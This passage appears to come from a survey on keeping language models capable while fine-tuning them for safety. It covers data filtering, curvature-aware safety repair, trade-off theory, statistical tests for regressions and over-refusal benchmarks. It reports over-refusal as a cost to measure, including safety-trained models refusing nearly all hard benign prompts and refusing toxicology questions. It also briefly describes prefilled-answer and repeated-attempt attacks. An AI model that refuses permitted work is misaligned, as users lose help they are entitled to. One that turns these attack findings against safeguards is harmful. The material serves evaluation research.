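| MetaMathQA | 37.1 | 3.3 | 3.46 | 3.60 |
| GSM8K | 40.3 | 7.4 | 3.95 | 4.11 |

Task performance changed only slightly, mostly for the better. However, Qwen3-8B still gave harmful answers to between 16.6 and 23.9 per cent of harmful prompts. Even a perfect filter would leave the harmless examples, and training on those alone can weaken refusals.

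On SlimOrca, filtering accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers. Without the extra emphasis on higher-weighted examples, the rate of harmful answers was 20.5 per cent, close to the full method's 19.7 per cent. The rate was 22.4 per cent when the method used only the distance to the trusted set, and 44.1 per cent, no better than ordinary fine-tuning, when it used only the distance from the harmful set.

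The trusted examples must come from the task itself. When Wang and colleagues replaced them with general safe answers from BeaverTails, the rate rose to 54.3 per cent, which was worse than doing nothing. This may be because many of those answers respond to dangerous questions, so the method favoured task examples on similar subjects.

Choosing the data took about 11 minutes and removed a fifth of the examples, which cut fine-tuning from 38 minutes to 34. Overall, the process took about 18 per cent longer than fine-tuning on all the examples.

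### Repairing safety afterwards

A developer who finds that fine-tuning has already made a model less safe can try to repair it. Bach and colleagues do this by raising the model's loss on harmful answers while limiting the rise in task loss:

$$\max_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\le L_{\text{task}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}})+0.1$$

A plain gradient step could damage the task. Their update instead multiplies the gradient of the harmful loss by the inverse of H, the matrix of the task loss's curvature:

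$$\Delta\theta=H^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{harm}}$$

For example, a model with two weights might be at a minimum of the task loss where the curvature is 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second. If the gradient of the harmful loss is (1, 1), the update points along (0.1, 10), so nearly all the movement is in the second weight. A step of (0.005, 0.5) raises the harmful loss by about 0.5 and the task loss by only 0.013. A plain gradient step with the same effect on the harmful loss would raise the task loss by 0.32.

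The full matrix is far too large to compute, so Bach and colleagues work only with the LoRA weights and use L-BFGS, which estimates inverse curvature from how the gradient changes over a few small steps. They repeat the repair three times. On one H100 processor, each round takes about seven and a half minutes for a model with 8 billion weights, and nearly all of that time is spent estimating curvature.

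After repair, the three models trained on Dolly gave harmful answers to 0.0, 1.5 and 3.0 per cent of prompts. Loss on the Dolly test examples rose by 0.1 to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, which had fallen from 76.4 to 60.2 per cent during fine-tuning, recovered to 75.1.

That recovery suggests the repair partly moves the model back towards the reference model. Each round also shrinks the LoRA weights slightly, and setting them to zero would restore the reference model exactly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the same effect as weight averaging. Comparing the repair with plain averaging at the same task loss would show how much the curvature adds.

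Bach and colleagues explain their success differently, arguing that fine-tuning leaves safety behaviour largely intact but less influential. Their evidence is that losses on individual harmful texts before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of at least 0.77 in all six models they examined. But the correlation would be high even if fine-tuning changed the loss on every text by the same amount. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.994, and its rate of harmful answers still rose from 0 to 24.7 per cent.

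### Why overlap between the data matters

Goel and colleagues suggest that the trade-off between safety and task performance comes from penalties that don't adapt. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, show when a conflict can remain even with ideal training. They analyse a developer who minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on substitute safety data. The resulting model's task loss exceeds the best possible by at most

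$$\lambda\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{both}}\hat D(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only prompts that appear in both datasets. D̂(x) is the share of the safety data with prompt x, μ̂ is the distribution of answers in the safety data, and μ_f is the distribution in the task data.

The proof compares the trained model with an ideal one that gives the task answers on every task prompt and the safety answers on all other prompts. The ideal model has a safety loss only on prompts that appear in both the task and safety data, and the trained model's total loss can't be higher than the ideal model's. If no prompts are shared, the bound is zero and there is no trade-off between safety and the task.

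Suppose 5 per cent of the safety prompts also appear in a toxicology tutor's task data. On these shared prompts, 90 per cent of the answers in the safety data are refusals, compared with 10 per cent in the task data. The KL divergence between the two is 1.76 nats, so with λ = 1 the task loss rises by at most 0.05 × 1.76 = 0.088. If the two datasets gave the same answers on the shared prompts, the bound would again be zero.

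Chen and colleagues prove that the loss on the original safety data approaches its minimum as λ grows and as the substitute data become more like the original. A developer therefore wants substitute data that closely match the original but rarely contradict the task.

These results assume that log probabilities are bounded, that the model can represent the answer distributions in all the datasets, and that training finds the exact minimum. The proof about task loss also assumes that a single set of weights can act as the ideal model, which is a strong assumption when prompts share weights. Taken literally, datasets overlap only where they share identical prompts, which real datasets seldom do. The theorem doesn't cover the way training on one prompt changes answers to similar ones in practice.

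Chen and colleagues also analyse limiting how far the weights may move from the aligned model, a method that needs no safety data. If the safety loss changes by at most L for each unit of movement, moving the weights by up to ε raises it by at most Lε. For the task, they assume that the slope of the loss changes smoothly and show that a steeper initial slope allows more improvement. That improvement is possible only if ε is large enough to allow the necessary step.

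In experiments on Llama-2-7B, limiting the weights held back task performance more than the loss penalty did. Training on code, which overlaps little with general instructions, came closest to the best achievable task loss. However, the "safety" data were Orca, a set of general instructions, and the researchers measured loss on it instead of harmful answers. The experiments therefore support the theory about two competing datasets but don't test refusals directly.

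### Refusal words and judgement in longer tasks

Methods that focus on refusal tokens may preserve the wording of refusals without preserving the model's judgement about when to refuse. Kim and Kim showed experimentally that a model can stay fairly safe without stock refusals by explaining the problem with a request. A model could also say "I cannot" as often as before but refuse the wrong requests. A test that counts refusal phrases, such as the one Bach and Tran used for some of their results, would miss this.

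The first few words of an answer also have too much influence on whether the rest is harmful. After the curvature-aware repair, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 3.0 per cent of harmful prompts in the normal test. When its answer already began with a few words that were not a refusal, the rate was 63.0 per cent, compared with 47.4 per cent for the original model and 78.4 per cent after plain LoRA. The repair restored much of the model's tendency to start with a refusal, but less of its ability to stop once it had begun to answer.

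Being able to stop after starting matters most in long tasks. Suppose an assistant is reorganising a company's files and finds, at the twentieth step, that the next command would delete another team's records. A safe assistant might skip that command, ask the user about it, and finish the rest. It can do all this without saying "I cannot", and refusing at the first step would have been wrong. Most of the safety tests above use harmful requests, usually answered in a single reply. The seven-method comparison instead used general questions and checked whether the model confirmed wrong answers. Neither test measures whether fine-tuning preserves judgement in long tasks. A KL penalty on the reference model's complete handling of such tasks would cover more than a few tokens, but it would help only if the reference model already handles them well.

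## Measuring whether performance was preserved

To check whether safety training preserved nominal performance, a developer gives the reference model and the new model the same ordinary inputs and compares their scores. The difference in scores also depends on chance, on how much safety the new model gained, and on which abilities the tests cover. Many researchers don't account for chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16 per cent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

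### Comparing methods fairly

All the methods should start from the same reference model and be tested with the same prompts, sampling settings and judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions moved safety scores by up to 24 points and changed the order of mid-ranked models.

Two methods rarely make a model equally safe, and the weaker one often keeps more nominal performance because it changed the model less. A developer can correct for this by training models with each method at several strengths and comparing them at the same level of safety. Suppose one model trained with method A solves 60 per cent of ordinary tasks with a harmful-answer rate of 10 per cent, and another solves 54 per cent with a rate of 4 per cent. A model trained with method B solves 58 per cent with a rate of 6 per cent. A straight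 line between A's two results gives 56 per cent at B's level of safety, so B is about two points better. The developer can check this estimate by training another model with A to near that level. If no particular safety level matters most, the developer can compare the methods' whole Pareto frontiers.

The choice of checkpoint can also determine the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on tasks with checkable answers. They used plain LoRA and Safe LoRA, which adjusts the task update to protect safety. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, including the share of 1,840 unsafe prompts that got harmful answers.

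| Version | GSM8K (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.9 | 5.1 |
| Plain LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.5 | 6.9 |
| Safe LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8 | 3.2 |
| Safe LoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7 | 2.5 |

How much performance Safe LoRA preserved depends on the checkpoint. The safest one lost most of what the model had learned. The most accurate one lost less than a point of accuracy and gave only about 12 more harmful answers than the safest.

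Developers should make such choices on a validation set and keep the final nominal tests out of them.

Several training runs are also necessary, because testing one model on more questions doesn't show how much results vary between runs. The protocol in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) uses five random seeds and estimates the variation between seeds separately from the variation between questions. Suppose five runs of a method lose 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 points. The average loss is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.35. With five runs, a 95 per cent interval extends 2.776 standard errors each way, so the method's true average loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5 points.

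### Adapting the attacks to the defence

If the attacks are too weak, a method that barely changed the model can appear to make it safer without reducing its performance. Reusing old attacks causes this problem. A perturbation found against the reference model may fail on the new model only because the decision boundary has moved, and a new search might find another that works. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues therefore search for new attacks against every model they compare in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*.

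The attacker should also have access to the defence. Bai and colleagues' mixing network and the circuit breakers that Schwinn attacked both looked much stronger before researchers adapted attacks to them.

Evaluators should fix the number of attempts per prompt in advance and use the same number for every model. A model that looks safe after one attempt per prompt may not be safe against an attacker who keeps trying. If a request draws a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one.

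### Lost and gained answers on 198 questions

GPQA results often come from a set of 198 questions. Suppose the reference model and the new model answer them as follows:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model right | 100 | 20 |
| Reference model wrong | 12 | 66 |

The score falls from 60.6 to 56.6 per cent, a net drop of 4.0 points. Let b be the number of answers lost, c the number gained and n the number of questions. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the change and its standard error as

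$$\Delta=\frac{c-b}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(c-b)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 20 and c = 12, the standard error is 2.84 points. The 95 per cent interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −9.6 to +1.5 points. The interval includes zero, so this result doesn't show a loss, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 5 or even 9 points.

Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a much wider interval, from −13.7 to +5.7. Comparing the models question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends, removes the variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

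*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version of this comparison, called McNemar's test. The test uses only the 32 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and the chance of 20 or more losses would be about 11 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence of a decline.

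Larger test sets can detect much smaller losses. Kübler and colleagues stored some of Llama-3.1-8B's internal values at lower precision, which lowered accuracy over several test sets by 0.79 points. According to their statistical test, a result at least this bad would have a probability of about one in 60,000 if the model had not become worse.

An unchanged model can also gain and lose correct answers from one run to the next. Rounding errors depend on the hardware and on which requests the computer processes together, so answers can differ even at temperature 0. Kübler and colleagues cite a study in which such effects changed reasoning models' accuracy by up to 9 per cent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. If two samples from the reference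 model differ on 28 of the 198 questions, most of the 32 differences between the reference model and the new model may be noise.

### Setting a margin in advance

A developer can nearly always report "no significant loss" by using a small enough test. A non-inferiority test avoids this by asking whether the data rule out a loss larger than a fixed margin. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the procedure:

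1. Before the experiment, choose the largest loss that would still count as preserved performance.
2. Measure the change and its 95 per cent interval.
3. Claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies above minus the margin.

With a 2-point margin, the whole interval would have to lie above −2. The interval in the GPQA example extends down to −9.6, so it fails, and it would also fail with a 5-point margin.

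The number of questions needed is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,p}{(m-d)^2}$$

where p is the share of questions on which the models disagree, m is the margin and d is the true loss. The 1.96 comes from the 95 per cent interval, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of passing. In the example, p is 32/198, or 16.2 per cent. If the new model is really as good as the old one, a 2-point margin needs about 3,200 questions, 16 times as many as GPQA has. If the new model is really one point worse, the test needs about 12,700. A 5-point margin with no true loss needs only about 500.

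Counting paraphrases as separate questions would exaggerate the sample size. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about self-interest and treated the results as 30 independent observations, not 180. Leaving out questions on which the models are unlikely to disagree is a better way to save computing. Kübler and colleagues found a way to cut MMLU-Pro almost in half while keeping most of the questions on which answers changed. The loss in percentage points looks larger on the shortened test, so the margin must still refer to the full one.

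Choosing the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose, because a developer can then pick one that the model passes. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) discloses a 3-point margin chosen this way, so its non-inferiority results are weaker evidence. The protocol in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* fixes a 2-point margin. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) instead bases the margin on known quantities, using half the improvement from an existing method or twice the original model's measurement noise, whichever is larger.

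Some experiments are too small to show equivalence, whatever the results. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) set an equivalence band of 2 points either side of zero, but the intervals in one comparison were at least 4.5 points wide, so they could not fit inside the 4-point band. Under the study's procedure, a result is inconclusive when the data show neither equivalence nor a difference.

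### Regressions hidden by an average

A model can improve on average and still fail on inputs that the reference model handled correctly. Angioni and colleagues call these failures negative flips. In the GPQA example, the net drop is 4.0 points, but the new model gets 20 questions wrong that the reference model got right, a negative flip rate of 10.1 per cent. If the new model had also correctly answered 20 questions that the reference model got wrong, the average would not have changed.

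Some flips between right and wrong answers come from guessing. If a model guesses on a four-choice question both before and after fine-tuning, it has a 1/4 × 3/4, or 18.75 per cent, chance of going from right to wrong, and the same chance of going from wrong to right. If it guessed both times on 80 of the 198 questions, we would expect about 15 losses and 15 gains from luck. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore corrects its measure of forgetting for guessing.

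The same problem affects robustness. A robustness negative flip is an input on which no attack succeeded against the old model but at least one succeeds against the new one. Angioni and colleagues compared seven published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10. When they replaced one with another that was more robust on average, about 2 to 6 per cent of images became vulnerable.

Their method, Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training (RCAT), fine-tunes the replacement to reduce both kinds of flip. For an attacked image x′ with label y, it minimises

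$$\gamma\,L\big(y,f(x')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{new}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{old model right on }x']\,D\big(f(x'),f_{\text{old}}(x')\big)$$

Here f is the model in training, which starts as a copy of the replacement f_new, and D is half the squared distance between logits. The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second keeps f near the replacement, and the third pulls f towards the old model, but only where the old model withstands the attack. The three weights add to 1. Angioni and colleagues chose them on a validation set to minimize flips of both kinds.

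The table shows one model update on CIFAR-10. PCT, an earlier method, trains the new model on clean images and matches its outputs to the old model's, especially where the old model's outputs were right. PCAT does the same with attacked images.

| Model | Clean error (%) | Negative flips (%) | Error under attack (%) | Robustness negative flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14.66 | – | 41.55 | – |
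| Replacement, no further training | 12.89 | 3.34 | 40.65 | 6.30 |
| Replacement with PCT | 6.77 | 1.20 | 66.10 | 26.10 |
| Replacement with PCAT | 9.80 | 2.10 | 47.55 | 10.95 |
| Replacement with RCAT | 11.25 | 2.30 | 40.45 | 6.00 |

PCT did by far the best on clean images, but it made a quarter of the images newly vulnerable. RCAT reduced both kinds of flip without losing robustness, but its effect on robustness flips was small. Over ten CIFAR-10 updates, it lowered their rate by an average of 0.18 points compared with simply replacing the model, while the standard deviation of a single measurement was about 0.5 points. Over four ImageNet updates, the average reduction was 0.66 points.

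These experiments replaced one robust model with another. When a developer fine-tunes an ordinary classifier with almost no robustness, few images can become newly vulnerable, so clean negative flips matter more. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a robustness flip is a harmful request that the old model refused and the new one answers. A developer can list and read these cases even when the average refusal rate has improved.

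### Accuracy across attack strengths

Robust accuracy at a single ε doesn't show how a classifier handles weaker attacks. Ngnawé and colleagues proposed expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all strengths from zero to the target:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{[0,\varepsilon_{\text{target}}]}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\text{target}}}\mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon\,d\varepsilon$$

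A developer estimates expected robustness by measuring accuracy at a few perturbation strengths and joining the points with straight lines. If accuracy is 80 per cent on clean images, 60 per cent at 2/255 and 30 per cent at 4/255, the two segments average 70 and 45 per cent, so expected robustness is their mean, 57.5 per cent.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. On Stanford Dogs, the Swin model trained with gradually increasing attacks was slightly less accurate at 4/255 than the one trained at fixed strength. But its expected robustness was higher, at 48.5 per cent compared with 44.2, because it was much more accurate on clean images. For a ConvNeXt model that was already robust, gradually increasing the attacks to a target of 8/255 on Aircraft raised clean accuracy from 74.7 to 78.0 per cent but reduced expected robustness from 62.2 to 57.1.

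Expected robustness weights every disturbance strength equally, which suits few real systems. An attacker will usually choose the strongest disturbance allowed, while most ordinary users send unaltered images. If 99 per cent of images were clean and the rest had attacks of random strength, the scheduled model's lead on Stanford Dogs would grow from 4.3 points to almost 11. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest adapting the weights to the application. Reporting clean accuracy separately is still necessary, because an average can hide a nominal loss behind a gain under attack.

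### Tests for over-refusal

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts and, for contrast, 200 that are really unsafe. Both sets are necessary because a model that answers everything would score perfectly on the harmless prompts. OR-Bench's hard set is much more difficult, and several of the safety-trained models described earlier refused nearly all of its prompts.

Results on one prompt set don't predict results on another. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused far more often on XSTest than on OR-Bench. It reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B 0.44 per cent. These percentages match 19 and 2 refusals out of all 450 prompts, including the unsafe ones. If that is how the study calculated them, the rates for the 250 safe prompts are 7.6 and 0.8 per cent.

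Small test sets also limit what a good score can show. A model that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still refuse up to about 1.2 per cent of similar prompts. The prompts are public, so they can end up in training data, as they did for circuit breakers. Some labels are also debatable. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of questions about private information, where a judge may disagree with the label.

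Refusals are easier to recognise than harmful answers. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, the correlation between two automatic judges' scores was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline answers. However, counting refusals misses answers that comply but leave out useful details, a change that Yoon and colleagues found in several languages. A developer should therefore also have people or an automatic judge compare the helpfulness of answers from before and after fine-tuning.

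Published refusal rates are hard to compare because developers often use different prompts and judges. The most informative measure of preservation is the change in refusal rate from the reference model to the new model on the same prompts.

### Safety scores need capability scores

An incoherent model can get a misleading safety score. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned chat models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Some models then answered safety questions with a single letter or word. These replies are harmless, so an accurate judge would rate them safe and give a broken model an excellent score. Llama Guard 3, the study's automatic judge, instead marked many of them as unsafe.

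The measured rate of harmful answers from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent after plain LoRA training on ARC. The safest checkpoint trained with Safe LoRA had a rate of 4.5 per cent. It is unclear how much of the difference came from safer behaviour and how much from more coherent answers. Plain LoRA also raised accuracy on ARC from 78.2 to 86.9 per cent, so task accuracy alone would not have revealed the rise in harmful answers.

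*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that judges gave more ambiguous safety labels to small language models' answers when those answers were poor or hard to interpret. A label between safe and unsafe could therefore partly reflect a model's low ability.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of the answers alongside the safety score. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, in their case GPT-2, and incoherent text tends to score high. Perplexity is only a rough check, because a fluent answer can still be nonsense. They also suggest rewriting safety questions in the format of the task, for example as multiple-choice questions for a model trained to answer with a letter.

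Using several safety benchmarks also matters, because a model can improve on one and decline on another. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly harmful BeaverTails prompts.

### What common test suites miss

Most test suites grade short answers, mainly in English, as right or wrong. A model can keep its average score on such a suite while losing abilities the suite doesn't test, so those abilities need their own tests.

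**Calibration.** A model may answer as accurately as before but become overconfident, as Gemma-3-12B did after instruction tuning. To measure this, a developer groups answers by the model's confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If the model gives 100 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

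Small losses accumulate over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, lowering the success rate per step from 99.5 to 99.0 per cent reduces the chance of finishing from 61 to 37 per cent. A test of single steps would need a very large sample to detect a half-point drop. Testing the model on complete tasks, such as fixing a bug in a software project, can reveal the damage with far fewer trials. The developer should also record how often the model stops early or asks for permission it doesn't need.

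An average score in English can hide losses in languages with little training data, just as LORE's average hid a large loss on satellite images. Evaluators should use the same questions in each language, have fluent speakers check them, and report the change for each language separately. If the model loses one point in English and eight in Amharic, weighting the results by traffic would make the Amharic loss almost invisible.

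**Collapsed reasoning.** Safety training can make a model stop reasoning too soon or never reach an answer. As well as overall accuracy, a developer can record the length of the reasoning, the share of questions that get a final answer, and accuracy on those questions. Testing with reasoning on and off can reveal other changes. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the models behaved no worse than one trained on correct advice until 90 per cent of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they behaved worse as the harmful share rose. Testing only with reasoning on could hide the loss of a skill in the same way.

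**Skill near the safety topic.** A model trained to refuse questions about poisons may become worse at toxicology, and a general test may miss this because few of its questions cover the subject. A developer can test the model on professional exam questions and practical cases in toxicology, counting right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong before safety training. Afterwards, it gets 60 right and 15 wrong and refuses 25. It is still right on 80 per cent of the questions it answers, so the lower score probably comes from over-refusal rather than lost knowledge. The developer can check this by looking at the reference model's answers to the 25 refused questions. If about 20 were right, the refused questions were no harder than the rest.
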